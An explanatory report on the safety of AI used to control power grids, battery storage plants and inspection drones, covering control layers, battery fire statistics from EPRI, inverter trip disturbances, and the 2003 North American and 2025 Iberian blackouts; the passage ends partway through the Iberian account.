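# The safety of AI that controls energy storage, power grids and inspection drones

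## How grids, batteries and inspection drones are controlled, and where AI enters

Electric utilities and battery operators use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand, to recommend how equipment should run and, less often, to run it. Power grids, battery plants and the drones that inspect power lines are all cyber-physical systems, in which software reads sensors and acts on a physical process, so a software error can have physical effects. Most of this software is not AI. Engineers have long automated grids with fixed rules and simple feedback, arranged in layers that act at different speeds. The layer where an AI system is added determines how quickly its mistakes take effect and which other devices can still correct them.

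### Supply, demand and the limits of a grid

Two facts make a grid hard to run, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official report on the North American blackout of 2003. Generators must produce electricity at the instant customers use it, because nobody can store it economically in large quantities. Operators also cannot send alternating current down a chosen line, because it spreads over every available path in inverse proportion to the path's impedance (its opposition to alternating current). Batteries have since eased the first difficulty, and the American Public Power Association reported more than 10 gigawatts of them in Texas by the end of 2024. But a battery helps only if it is controlled so that it delivers or absorbs the right amount of power at the right moment.

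Frequency shows whether supply and demand match. Alternating current runs in regular cycles, 60 a second (60 hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe, and the conventional generators on an interconnected grid all turn in step with these cycles. The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from NERC, the body responsible for grid reliability in North America, compares frequency to the water level in a tank that pumps fill and customers drain. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow and the frequency falls. Large swings cause vibrations that can damage turbine blades, and at very low frequencies automatic relays cut off blocks of customers to save the rest of the system. The European Union's 2017 regulation on operating transmission systems sets a narrow standard range for continental Europe, 50 millihertz (0.1 per cent) either side of 50 hertz.

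Voltage differs from place to place, so operators have to control it locally, largely with reactive power. This is the energy that builds up electric and magnetic fields in motors, transformers and power lines. Reactive power travels poorly over heavily loaded lines, and voltage can collapse in an area that is short of it. Voltage that is too high can break down insulation and cause arcs. Engineers state voltage per unit, as a fraction of its nominal value, so 1.05 means 5% above nominal. For lines between 300 and 400 kilovolts in continental Europe, the permitted range is 0.90 to 1.05.

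The third limit is heat. Current warms a line, the metal expands, and the line sags towards trees and other objects, where it can cause a short circuit. Line loading is the flow on a line divided by its thermal limit, and a line is overloaded when this exceeds 1. Operators cannot directly reduce the flow on one line, so they relieve an overload mainly by changing how much power generators elsewhere produce.

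Besides staying within all these limits, operators must meet the N-1 criterion, which requires that the grid would stay within its emergency limits after losing any single element, such as its most important generator or line. After a loss, the task force explains, the rules of the time gave operators at most 30 minutes to get the system ready for the next one. Computers help by simulating the listed losses one at a time. They start from state estimation, which computes the most likely condition of the whole grid from a limited set of imperfect measurements. The criterion matters for judging AI because a controller can keep every line below its limit all day and still leave the grid in a state where one broken insulator could start a cascade. That controller would get a perfect score on a test that counts only actual overloads.

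### The control layers, by speed

Protective devices act in milliseconds. A relay opens a circuit breaker when measured current or voltage crosses a fixed threshold. Two short circuits in southern California in 2022 lasted about 4.5 and 4 cycles, or roughly 75 and 67 milliseconds, according to *2022 California Battery Energy Storage System Disturbances* (2023), a joint investigation by NERC and WECC, the reliability body for the western grid.

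Automatic regulation works over seconds. The spinning mass of the generators slows any change of frequency at first, and governors then adjust each generator's output, much as cruise control adjusts a car's engine. A setting called droop, written R, fixes how strongly a plant responds:

change in output ÷ rated output = −(change in frequency ÷ nominal frequency) ÷ R

ESIG's *Grid Reliability During Normal Operations* (2025), a set of training slides from an industry association, gives an example with the usual droop of 5%. When the frequency rises by 1%, to 60.6 hertz, the plant cuts its output by 20% for as long as the frequency stays high. The plant doesn't respond within a small deadband around the nominal frequency, typically 17 or 36 millihertz, so that its output doesn't constantly fluctuate. Plants that connect through power electronics can respond faster than governors, and some can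 respond fully within half a second.

Governors stop a fall in frequency but do not undo it. That job belongs to automatic generation control, which gathers measurements every two to six seconds and computes an "area control error" for its part of the grid. Leaving aside small corrections for meter and clock errors, the formula is:

error = (actual net export − scheduled net export) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

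B is the area's agreed share of frequency support, a negative number in megawatts per tenth of a hertz. In NERC's example, an area with a B of −50 has arranged to import 300 megawatts but imports 310, while the frequency is 60.01 hertz. The error is −10 − (−5) = −5 megawatts, so the area should generate 5 megawatts more, even though the frequency is slightly high. Software of this kind sends its corrections to power stations without a person approving each one.

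Dispatch sets how much power each generator or battery delivers or absorbs, and when, over minutes to hours. Operators and market software share the work. Maintenance runs over weeks. Planners schedule outages, crews cut back trees, and inspectors look for damaged parts, increasingly with drones.

The slower layers set targets for the faster ones, and the faster ones can act against a bad target before operators notice it. But a poor dispatch decision can leave the faster layers without the spare capacity or stored energy they need. A governor cannot raise the output of a generator that is already at its maximum, and a battery that the dispatch software has emptied cannot support the frequency.

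### Inside a battery plant and a drone

A grid battery consists of thousands of cells, usually lithium-ion, which engineers group into modules and racks. The plant's controllers need to know the state of charge, the energy left as a percentage of capacity. No instrument measures it directly; software estimates it from voltage, current and temperature. The battery management system monitors those same quantities and disconnects cells when one of them leaves its limits. An inverter converts the cells' direct current into the grid's alternating current and back. Above these sits the plant's energy management system, which decides when to charge and discharge, often with electricity prices in view. (Grid control rooms use the same name for their own software.)

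In a battery system, simpler devices can override more sophisticated ones. According to Viswanathan and Parker's *Energy Storage Safety & Risk Mitigation*, the energy management system controls the battery within the range that the battery management system allows. The inverter's own protective settings can also shut it down, whatever the dispatch software has ordered. An AI system that chooses charging times can therefore lose money or wear out cells, but it should not be able to push a cell past its voltage limit as long as the simpler devices work. That protection can fail if one faulty sensor feeds both the AI and the system meant to restrain it, which engineers call common-cause failure. Even when the protection works, it usually disconnects the battery, which also affects the grid.

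A drone has a similar arrangement on a smaller scale. The autopilot keeps it level and on course by adjusting the motors many times a second, using motion sensors and satellite positioning. Perception software uses camera images or laser scans to identify and locate nearby objects such as towers and wires, and sometimes defects such as cracked insulators. Mission planning sets the route, the distance to keep from the power line and the battery level at which the drone must return.

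Learned components in inspection drones are most common in perception, which includes both detecting obstacles and finding defects. A drone that fails to detect a wire can crash within a second. Missing a crack doesn't endanger the flight, but the damaged part stays in service until the next inspection or until it fails. A good score on one task is little evidence of good performance on the other.

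### Four kinds of AI

Forecasters predict quantities such as demand, sunshine or wind. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes forecasts of demand from minutes to days ahead and of the output of wind and solar plants. It also describes AI tools that set line ratings according to the weather, allowing more power on a line when the air is cool or windy. These forecasts don't operate equipment themselves, but they change the limit against which every later check compares the flow. Suppose a line carries 1,000 megawatts, the tool sets its limit at 1,100 and the true limit is 950. The control room calculates that the line is at 91% of its limit and raises no alarm, when the line is actually at 105%.

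A second kind approximates an optimisation. Grid operators repeatedly solve the optimal power flow problem, which is to choose generator outputs p₁, p₂, … that minimise total cost while total output equals demand plus losses, every line stays within its thermal limit and every generator stays within its range. Conventional solvers take time on a large grid, especially when they must also allow for every N-1 loss. Researchers therefore train neural networks on many solved cases to map demand patterns directly to near-optimal outputs. Ordinary training minimises the average error over those cases but does not guarantee that each answer respects every limit, so an answer very close to the best one can still overload a line.

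Reinforcement learning produces the third kind. It trains a controller by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The result is a policy, a rule (often a neural network) that turns observations into actions. Trial and error on a live grid would cause real overloads, so developers generally train in a simulator. This is sometimes a digital twin, a computer model of a particular grid or plant used to predict what an action would do. Errors in the simulator carry over into the policy, as do omissions from the reward. If a battery controller's reward counts revenue but not wear on the cells, training favours cycling the battery hard whenever that earns more.

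Language-model agents plan and act by calling software tools. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent observes its environment, reasons about what to do, issues a command or uses a tool, and updates its memory before starting again. The agent can put together a sequence of actions that no programmer wrote in advance. This ability is appealing because grid emergencies rarely match written procedures, but it also makes the agent hard to test, since errors can build up from one cycle to the next and some actions may be irreversible.

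The four kinds of AI tend to be used in different layers of the control system. In December 2025, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, issued guidance with seven partners titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It places predictive models typically in the layers close to the equipment and language models in the business systems above. Some local controllers already run small trained models to spot anomalies or balance loads. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can fabricate plausible but false information. An agent that reasons and calls several tools for each decision is also too slow for protection and most automatic regulation, so dispatch is about the fastest layer where it could be useful.

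All four are vulnerable to distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it meets in use. The change may be abrupt, as when a storm takes out several lines together, or slow, as when customers install solar panels and the daily pattern of demand changes. Al-Refai and colleagues apply a partial solution from car safety engineering to agents. The developer defines the conditions for which the system is meant, detects when it has left them, and switches to a safe fallback. Detection is the hard part, because a model can produce a confident answer far outside its training data even when all the sensors are working.

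### Advice and closed-loop control

AI can be used in an advisory role, where it recommends actions and a person decides, or in closed-loop control, where equipment carries out its actions without a person approving each one first. In an International Energy Agency survey cited by CSIS, grid operators preferred software to have an advisory role. 70% reported using AI to manage and plan their assets, but only 23% reported using it for daily operations such as load forecasting.

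The line between AI that advises and AI that controls is not always clear. A forecasting model that feeds an automatic dispatch program is part of a closed loop, even though it only produces a number. An advisory system also comes close to closed-loop control when an operator accepts its recommendations hundreds of times without checking. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode the manual skills operators need when it fails, and that false alarms distract operators and add to their workload. They also warn that when AI acts directly on equipment, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

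A person also has no time to approve a decision that must take effect in 75 milliseconds, or in five seconds. Below the dispatch layer, the choice is therefore between kinds of automation. The usual protection there is runtime assurance, which checks a controller while it operates and overrides it or switches to a simpler controller when a limit is at risk. One form of runtime assurance is a safety filter, which blocks or alters individual actions that it predicts would break a limit.

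### When a safe battery makes a less safe grid

Safety engineering distinguishes between hazards, failure modes, reliability and safety. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as an overheated cell or a drone close to a live line. A failure mode is a particular way a component fails. A sensor, for example, may stick at its last value, drift or stop reporting, and each of these calls for a different defence. Reliability is the ability to perform a stated function under stated conditions for a stated time. Al-Refai and colleagues define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. Reliability does not guarantee safety, because a device can reliably do something dangerous. A battery that shuts down at every small irregularity can be safe but unreliable.

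Even when protection isolates a fault on time, other plants may cut their output, as happened in California in 2022. On 9 March a circuit breaker failed inside a gas-fired power station in Riverside County, and 694 megawatts of gas generation went offline. Protection isolated the fault on time, but during the fault, plants that connect through inverters cut their output by a further 408 megawatts, including 124 from batteries. The grid lost 1,102 megawatts in all, and the frequency dropped to 59.916 hertz before recovering within three minutes. On 6 April another fault, at a new battery plant under test, led to an unexpected loss of 498 megawatts from inverter-connected plants.

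Many of the battery inverters had stopped because their internal protection detected unbalanced currents above a programmed threshold. The protection worked as programmed, but it cut generation just when the grid was short of it. According to ESIG, a plant in such cases must stay online unless its equipment could be damaged. NERC and WECC concluded that the plants should have ridden through these faults, and they blamed poor commissioning and inadequate checks before connection. The conflict between protecting the inverters and supporting the grid was therefore largely due to settings. Engineers could reduce it but not eliminate it, because some faults would destroy an inverter that stayed connected.

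The problem persists. *IBRWG Recent Ride Through Events* (2026), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes an event on 30 June 2026 in which generators cut 401 megawatts and the frequency fell to 59.975 hertz. Most sites reduced their output partially or were slow to restore it, but did not trip offline. Large consumers can cause the opposite problem, a loss of demand. *Inadequate Inverter Performance and Modeling*, from MRO, a regional reliability body in the American Midwest, describes a disturbance after which several large data centres disconnected and the grid lost 1,500 megawatts of demand.

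Batteries can also help stabilise a grid. When a cable link carrying 1.4 gigawatts to Britain failed, batteries under contract for frequency services supplied more than 450 megawatts, according to Energy-Storage.news' *UK loses 1.4GW of power in interconnector trip*. Whether a battery helps or harms the grid then depends on what its owner has set it to do. An AI system that optimises a single plant will not take the grid's needs into account unless somebody has written them into its objective or limits.

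### What separates physical control from ordinary software

A burned battery cell or a drone that has hit a wire can't be restored from a backup, as a damaged database usually can. Physical control also has hard deadlines, because a correct command is useless if it arrives after the grid's frequency has collapsed. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that AI systems may fail to meet the timing requirements of industrial equipment, and that placing part of the control software in the cloud can add delay.

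Operators can't shut down a grid to investigate a malfunction, as they could with a web service, because demand continues every second and switching everything off would cause the blackout they are trying to prevent. Restarting after a blackout takes careful coordination and generators that can start without outside power. A battery plant can disconnect from the grid, but its cells still hold energy and a fire inside it may continue. A drone can hover only until its battery runs low. The agencies therefore ask for a fallback to conventional automation or manual control, which has to be ready in advance.

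The failures that can follow fall into six overlapping kinds, and a serious accident will often involve more than one. The examples are hypothetical, except for the tripping inverters.

| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | The controller works as designed on false data | A drifting sensor makes a nearly full battery appear half full |
| Wrong model | The software misrepresents the equipment | A digital twin omits the inverters' trip settings, so a risky action looks safe |
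| Wrong objective | The controller pursues a goal that leaves out something important | A battery policy earns more by wearing out the cells |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Reality moves outside the training data | A demand forecaster trained on mild summers meets a record heatwave |
| Bad interaction between components | Each part follows its own rules and the combination does harm | Many inverters trip on one fault and deepen the shortage of power |
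| Failed handover to a person | Control passes to someone who lacks the time, information or practice to use it | A drone returns control to a pilot who cannot see the wire ahead |

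## Incident records from battery storage

Most of the examples in that table are hypothetical, but there are records of real grid battery failures, in two sets that hardly overlap. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a public database of fires, explosions and other dangerous events. Reports by reliability bodies, and occasionally court records, cover batteries that stayed intact but failed to support the grid as needed. Nobody compiled either set with AI in mind, but both show where the control of a battery plant goes wrong.

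### 81 incidents and 26 explanations

EPRI started its database in 2021, after a series of fires in South Korea and an explosion in Surprise, Arizona, that injured four firefighters. Its staff search news reports, company statements and published investigations for failures at grid-connected and commercial batteries since 2011. They leave out home batteries, fires that spread to the battery from outside, and breakdowns that put nobody in extra danger.

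*Insights from EPRI's Battery Energy Storage Systems (BESS) Failure Incident Database* (EPRI, 2024), published in May 2024, was the first attempt to explain these incidents as a group. EPRI produced it with TWAICE, a battery software company, and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy. The database then held 81 incidents, and the researchers had enough information to say what went wrong in 26 of them.

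The researchers gave each of the 26 incidents two labels. One is the root cause: design, manufacturing, operation, or "integration, assembly and construction", which covers mismatched components, faulty installation and inadequate commissioning (the checks before a plant enters service). The other is the part that failed: the cells and modules, the controls (including sensors, communications, the battery management system and the energy management system), or the "balance of system", which is everything else, such as wiring, enclosures, cooling and fire suppression. If an incident had several causes, they gave it several labels.

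Only three of the 26 incidents came directly from the cells. The most common root cause was integration, assembly and construction, with 10 incidents according to Utility Dive. Most of these involved balance-of-system parts from different suppliers. Every failure classed as operational occurred in the controls.

The finding about operational failures is less striking than it sounds, because it nearly follows from the definitions. The researchers call a failure operational when a battery charges, discharges or rests outside the range its parts can tolerate, or when the system measures voltage, current or temperature wrongly. The controls exist to measure those quantities and enforce that range, so an operational failure could hardly lie anywhere else.

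The low number of incidents blamed on cells also depends on how the researchers assigned blame. Some batteries caught fire at a charge, voltage or current that their cells could not withstand. The researchers blamed the controls for these fires because tighter limits would have prevented them, though better cells might have prevented them too. This convention is still useful for controller designers because it identifies the fires that different limits could have stopped.

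The 55 unexplained incidents are a bigger problem, because depending on how many of them began in a cell, cells could account for anywhere from 3 of the 81 incidents (4%) to 58 (72%). The true share is presumably well inside that range, but it is probably higher than the classified cases suggest, because fire tends to destroy the evidence of a manufacturing defect. Owners and manufacturers often keep their investigations private, sometimes for legal reasons, and as of May 2024 no American jurisdiction required them to report incidents. Where no published investigation named a cause, the researchers relied on their engineering judgement and on interviews with experts, all based in the United States.

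TWAICE also has a commercial interest, because it sells battery analytics and the study recommends battery monitoring and analytics to remedy operational failures. That does not make the classification wrong, and a national laboratory also put its name to it, but outsiders cannot check the judgements behind it.

Among battery storage failures where EPRI knew the age of the system, 72% happened during construction, commissioning or the first two years of operation. At some sites the monitoring and communications were not yet running, so a leak or a loss of insulation could grow into a large fire. At the Victoria Big Battery in Australia in 2021, a coolant leak during commissioning led to a fire that spread across two units. An AI monitor that depends on the plant's own data would have received none at such a site. Even after the data started to arrive, it would have had little history from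 that plant to learn from during the riskiest period.

### Full batteries in South Korea

The clearest evidence about control limits comes from South Korea. The government paid generous incentives for batteries, especially those built alongside solar farms, and the number of installations rose from 30 in 2013 to 947 in 2018, but safety standards did not keep up. Of the 30 incidents EPRI lists worldwide for 2018 and 2019, 27 happened in South Korea, roughly one for every 35 installations the country had by 2018.

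Seven of the failures that the 2024 study classed as operational belong to this cluster. Many of the batteries had been charged above the recommended limit shortly before they caught fire, and a significant fraction of the fires began at a state of charge above 90%. The incident table on an older version of EPRI's database page also lists 18 of the 27 Korean batteries as "charged, inactive" when they failed, meaning full and neither charging nor discharging.

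A full cell can release more energy if it short-circuits internally. Yet a profitable dispatch policy would often keep a battery full, buying solar power at midday, when it is cheap, and holding it for the evening. The price data doesn't show that the last 10% of charge is hazardous, so the battery management system has to set the limit. If that limit is too generous, the dispatch software can stay within it and still hold cells in a dangerous state. Even a sensible limit applies only to estimated charge, and ESS News' *Operational issues hit returns in one in five battery storage projects* reports that errors of 15% in either direction are common in lithium iron phosphate batteries.

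It is less certain that high charge caused the fires. The researchers say that defective cells may have been to blame and that they lacked the evidence to decide. Batteries beside solar farms can also spend much of the day full, so many fires would start in full batteries even if the charge made no difference. To rule this out, investigators would have to compare the share of fires in full batteries with the share of time such batteries spend full, and EPRI's table lacks the figures for this comparison. Utility Dive reports that a Korean expert panel blamed poor installation, poor operating procedures, inadequate electrical protection and missing system controls. Lowering the maximum charge looks like a sensible precaution, but on this evidence it would not have prevented all of the fires.

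### Two days of alarms at Elkhorn

The fire at Elkhorn, a battery at Moss Landing in California, is much better documented because the manufacturer, Tesla, and the owner, Pacific Gas & Electric, published their investigation. The plant could deliver 182.5 megawatts and had been running for about six months when one of its units burned on 20 September 2022.

According to EPRI's account of the investigation, somebody installed a vent shield incorrectly and dislodged a valve, which left an opening in the unit's enclosure that let rainwater in. The plant recorded alarms for a loss of insulation, a sign that current could leak out of the live parts, but these alarms did not reach the operator as they should have. The water caused electrical arcing inside the unit, and the arcing set off thermal runaway, in which a cell's heat speeds up chemical reactions that release still more heat. Two days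 after the first alarms, the fire department received reports of smoke and fire, and the whole unit was lost.

EPRI concluded that proper reporting of the alarms could have kept the original fault from growing into a fire of that size. It therefore listed both a construction failure in the balance of system and a design failure in the controls as root causes.

The sensors at Elkhorn worked, and the plant's software registered the fault well before anyone saw smoke, but the handover to a person failed. An AI system that ranks alarms would operate at this point. It could help by moving an insulation alarm to the top of the operator's list, or do harm by filtering the alarm out as a nuisance, particularly if most of the insulation alarms in its training data had been harmless. Testing such a tool only on whether it detects faults would not reveal this risk. A fixed rule might have been enough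 at Elkhorn, such as a rule to telephone a duty engineer whenever nobody acknowledges an insulation alarm within an hour.

Three of the four design-related failures in 2023 involved a single product, installed in New York and Idaho, whose enclosure let water into the battery compartment. Every site that bought the product got the same flaw. A software flaw can spread in the same way, and faster, if a supplier sends the same update to a whole fleet.

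### What a 99% fall in the failure rate means

These incidents have become far rarer relative to the amount of storage in the world. On 5 October 2026 EPRI released an analysis, *Risk Factors and Failure Statistics of Lithium-Ion BESS*. Journalists differed on its main figure, the fall in yearly failures per gigawatt-hour between 2018 and 2025. Bonner (2026) reported 99% in *Global BESS failure rates declined 99% between 2018 and 2025*, while Martucci (2026) reported 98% in *Battery system failures fell 98% in 7 years*.

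EPRI's *BESS Failure Incident Database* gives a 99% fall in the failure rate from 2018 to the end of 2025, and an EPRI manager used the same figure in June (Gardow (2026), in *Building Community Support for Energy Storage*). The older version of the database page gave 98% for 2018 to 2024, and the lower number in the press may come from that version. A 99% fall leaves half the failure rate that a 98% fall does (1% of the 2018 level rather than 2%), although rounding could account for much of the difference.

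EPRI calculates the rate as

failures in the year ÷ total capacity installed by then

and nearly all of the change has come from the capacity. The yearly counts from 2018 to 2023, in another EPRI paper, were 16, 14, 4, 11, 12 and 15. Over the same period, according to EPRI Journal (2026), the world's battery storage grew about 65-fold. If the number of failures stays level while capacity grows 65-fold, the rate falls by 1 − 1/65, or 98.5%. This is real progress, because batteries as dangerous as those of 2018 would have produced about 65 times as many incidents. But the number of fires that emergency services had to deal with in 2023 was almost the same as in 2018.

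The starting year is also unusual. All 16 incidents that EPRI lists for 2018 were in South Korea, and all 15 for 2023 were elsewhere. The percentage therefore compares a badly regulated boom in one country with the rest of the world five years later. Because the table has no 2018 incidents outside South Korea, it can't be used to calculate a percentage fall for the rest of the world. Some incidents may be missing because fewer made the news in those years, as EPRI acknowledges.

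Dividing by gigawatt-hours also hides the size of plants. If developers replaced batteries that can run for one hour with batteries of the same power that can run for four, the rate per gigawatt-hour would drop by three quarters with the same number of fires. EPRI switched its own statistics from gigawatts to gigawatt-hours, so the 97% fall it reported for 2018 to 2023 is not directly comparable with the later figures.

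The failure rate also does not reflect severity. In January 2025, a fire broke out in a 1,200-megawatt-hour battery inside a building at Moss Landing, a different plant from Elkhorn. Police ordered an evacuation, authorities closed a highway, and the school district shut all its schools, according to the entry in Santa Fe County's copy of the EPRI data. That fire counts as one incident in the failure rate, as does the loss of a single unit at Elkhorn.

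The October analysis examines severity separately. Of the 150 incidents it covers, 18 included an explosion, according to EcoPortal's *Nuevo informe del EPRI desmitifica el peligro de incendios* (2026), and 93% caused no injury or death. Bonner adds that no fire at a utility-scale battery is known to have spread beyond the site. Indoor batteries account for a disproportionate share of failures and suffer more damage when they fail. EPRI finds that systems fail less often as they age and that newer designs do better than older ones, and it recommends safety reviews and retrofits for the early systems. It compares the present failure rate with that of large oil-filled transformers, which utilities have used for decades. These findings rest on a small sample, as EPRI acknowledges, and few batteries are old enough to show how they behave near the end of their lives.

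### Batteries that fail the grid without burning

A battery can also cause harm by failing to supply power. The two 2022 disturbances in southern California described in the previous section involved no battery fire, so a database of dangerous incidents would not include them.

The inverters stopped mainly because of their protective settings. Dispatch software, learned or otherwise, played no part in the shutdown. But a program that treats these batteries as a reserve will overestimate the available power when the reserve is needed. Ordinary operating data will not reveal the problem, because the inverters work normally until a fault occurs.

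The Hornsdale Power Reserve, a large battery in South Australia, failed in a less visible way. Between July and November 2019, its operator offered the electricity market more frequency support than the battery could deliver, and was paid for standing ready. The Australian Energy Regulator sued, and in 2022 the Federal Court ordered the company to pay A$900,000. The company was penalised for its offers, so the penalty alone does not prove that a change in software or settings caused the shortfall, but such a change could easily have this effect. Under the droop formula in the previous section, raising a battery's droop from 2% to 4% halves its response to the same drop in frequency, and nobody would notice the change while the grid's frequency stayed steady.

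An automated bidding program that learns from market results would miss a battery's failure to deliver the frequency support it sells, because the income would stay steady and nothing would reveal the fault until a large generator tripped. The remedy is to test the battery's response regularly and base its offers on the measured result instead of the rated capability.

Statistics on these quieter failures are poor. EPRI's *Pathways to Improved Energy Storage Reliability* (2024) set out to apply the institute's methods for generators and transformers to batteries. Enlit World's account of the findings mentions signs that some storage systems are less reliable than older kinds of utility equipment. But the data for commercial batteries usually cover less than five years and follow no common format, whereas utilities have more than 30 years of records for their older equipment.

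### Why nobody can calculate an AI failure rate

EPRI's incident table lists the battery's size, maker, use and age, and what it was doing when it failed, but not the software that was running it. The "controls" label in the 2024 study covers a broken temperature sensor, a fixed limit set too high and, in principle, a neural network that chose a bad charging schedule, so a reader can't use the label to tell these apart. Published investigations rarely mention whether any component had learned its behaviour from data.

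Calculating an AI failure rate would require the number of failures in which a learned controller played a part and the amount of storage under such control, but both are unknown. The records do show the hazards that an AI controller inherits when it takes over a battery plant: limits that are too wide, alarms that reach nobody, protective settings that the layer above has no information about, and water in the enclosure. Better dispatch could reduce the danger from wide limits but not from water.

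Because battery fires are rare, a new controller would have to operate for a long time before its record could show much about its safety. Fifteen failures a year across 500 gigawatt-hours of storage, for example, would be a rate of 0.03 failures per gigawatt-hour per year. If failures occur independently and m is the number expected, the chance of seeing none is e^(−m), which falls to 5% when m reaches 3. An operator would therefore need 3 ÷ 0.03 = 100 gigawatt-hour-years without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that the new controller had not raised the rate. That is about 137 plants of Elkhorn's size running for a year. Showing that the controller had made the plants safer would take even longer, and so would supporting any claim about control failures alone, since they are only a fraction of the total.

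Engineers could partly work around this by combining failure rates for individual components, as they do in other industries, but those rates are missing too. *Evaluating Hazards and Risk Mitigation for Utility-Scale Lithium-Ion Battery Energy Storage Systems* (Steranka, 2026), a presentation for fire engineers, lists failure statistics for cells and other battery components among the remaining research gaps.

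Ryan Franks of TWAICE, who co-wrote the 2024 study, told Utility Dive that stricter oversight, closer to that of aviation, would produce better information about failures. He suggested building on the power plant availability data that NERC already collects. Some small additions would be useful for AI: the software version, the limits in force at the time, the last commands before the failure, and whether a person had approved them.

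## Blackouts and disturbances involving automatic grid control

Large blackouts are usually better documented than battery fires because control rooms log measurements and record phone calls. Investigators can often determine which device acted, at what second, and why. The official accounts of the 2003 blackout in North America, the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, and the 2026 mass disconnection of data centres in Virginia describe a great deal of conventional automation but no learned controller. Some of that automation failed, and some worked as designed.

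### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The 2003 blackout cut power to about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario, interrupting 61,800 megawatts of demand. It began in the area run by FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. In its 2004 final report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force calculated that the grid there still met the N-1 criterion at 15:05 that afternoon, meaning it could have withstood any one of more than 800 possible losses. The task force therefore ruled out heavy power flows, unavailable generators and low voltages earlier in the day as direct causes.

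But FirstEnergy's operators had already lost their alarms for changes in equipment state. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm program in their energy management system stalled while processing a single event, and new data piled up behind it until the buffers overflowed. The rest of the system kept collecting valid measurements. FirstEnergy had not set up a warning for a failure of the alarm program.

When the main server failed at 14:41, its programs moved automatically to a standby machine. The alarm program was still stalled after the move, and the standby failed 13 minutes later. The standby was meant to protect against broken hardware, but both machines ran the same stalled program, so this was a common-cause failure. Screens that normally refreshed every 1 to 3 seconds took up to 59 seconds, and chart recorders kept drawing the last valid measurement as a flat line. Automatic pages alerted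 the computer staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08 and thought they had fixed the problem. They did not check with the operators, and the alarms stayed frozen. An operator first told the computer staff about the missing alarms at 15:42.

By then FirstEnergy had lost three 345-kilovolt lines to overgrown trees. The first, Harding–Chamberlin, tripped at 15:05 while carrying 44% of its rated flow. Hanna–Juniper followed at 15:32 at 88% and Star–South Canton at 15:41 at 93% of its emergency rating. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. None of the three had exceeded its emergency limit, so a controller that monitored only line loading would not have detected an overload on any of them before it tripped. A neighbouring utility had phoned at 14:32 about a brief trip of Star–South Canton, but FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report.

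MISO, the organisation that coordinated reliability across much of the Midwest, might have noticed FirstEnergy's condition sooner, but its state estimator was not producing usable results. A state estimator compares measurements with a model of which lines are in service, and it may find no solution when the two disagree. At 14:02 a line near Dayton had tripped, but MISO's model was not updated to reflect the change. MISO could not fully identify FirstEnergy's condition until 16:04. It did receive signals that circuit breakers on the Harding–Chamberlin line had opened, but its software did not link those breakers to the loss of a line, and its staff discovered the loss only that evening.

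Another 345-kilovolt line, Sammis–Star, tripped at 16:05:57. Lines and generators then disconnected automatically across the region, and by 16:12 the northeastern grid had broken into separate islands. The first line had failed an hour before this final stage, but the operators did not know during that hour that they needed to act.

The task force's first recommendation was that governments make reliability rules mandatory and enforce them with substantial penalties. NERC's policies were voluntary at the time and had no detailed requirements for monitoring and testing critical control-room software, so FirstEnergy could restart a server without having to prove that the alarms worked again.

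### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout took about 90 seconds. The trade publication Digital Substation puts the lost demand at 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal, the whole of the national load in both countries. A panel of 49 experts investigated, led by engineers from the Austrian and Hungarian grid operators. In a briefing on its conclusions, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel called the event the first blackout of its kind, because excessive voltage caused it. (ENTSO-E is the association of Europe's transmission operators.)

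Voltage rises when lines and equipment produce more reactive power than the grid absorbs. Conventional power stations can be set to absorb more as the voltage goes up. Spanish rules instead had wind and solar plants run at a fixed power factor, which ties the reactive power they absorb to their output:

reactive power absorbed = k × power output

Voltage does not appear in this formula. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) gives a power factor range of 0.98 to 1, so k was at most about 0.2. When such plants cut their output by 500 megawatts, the grid could lose up to about 100 megavars (the unit of reactive power) of absorption, even if the voltage was already too high.

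Voltages began to vary noticeably at 10:30 that morning. Shortly after noon, and again at 12:19, power started to oscillate between parts of the European grid. Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed procedure by cutting exports and reconnecting lines. The oscillations died down, but these measures raised the voltage because lightly loaded lines absorb less reactive power, according to POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a digest of the panel's 472-page report.

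Operators could lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but they had to do it manually. They had disconnected some of the reactors minutes earlier, when the oscillations were pulling the voltage down. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.

| Time | What happened | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
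| From 12:32:00 | Voltage climbs as large renewable plants reduce output and small ones reduce output or disconnect | about 708 MW |
| 12:32:57 | Overvoltage protection trips a transformer near Granada | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–18 | Wind and solar plants disconnect in five provinces | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
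| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip | |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects | |

Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so losing it raised the voltage further and tripped the next plants. In three sudden steps between 12:32:57 and 12:33:18, the grid lost 2,010 megawatts of generation, equal to only about 6% of the demand that was eventually cut off.

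Spain's fixed settings left almost no margin between the highest permitted grid voltage and the voltage at which power plants could disconnect. Most of continental Europe keeps its 400-kilovolt grid below 420 kilovolts, or 1.05 per unit. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts, about 1.09 per unit, but required power plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. Some plants disconnected even earlier because their owners had set the protection below the required threshold or without the delay that lets a short spike pass.

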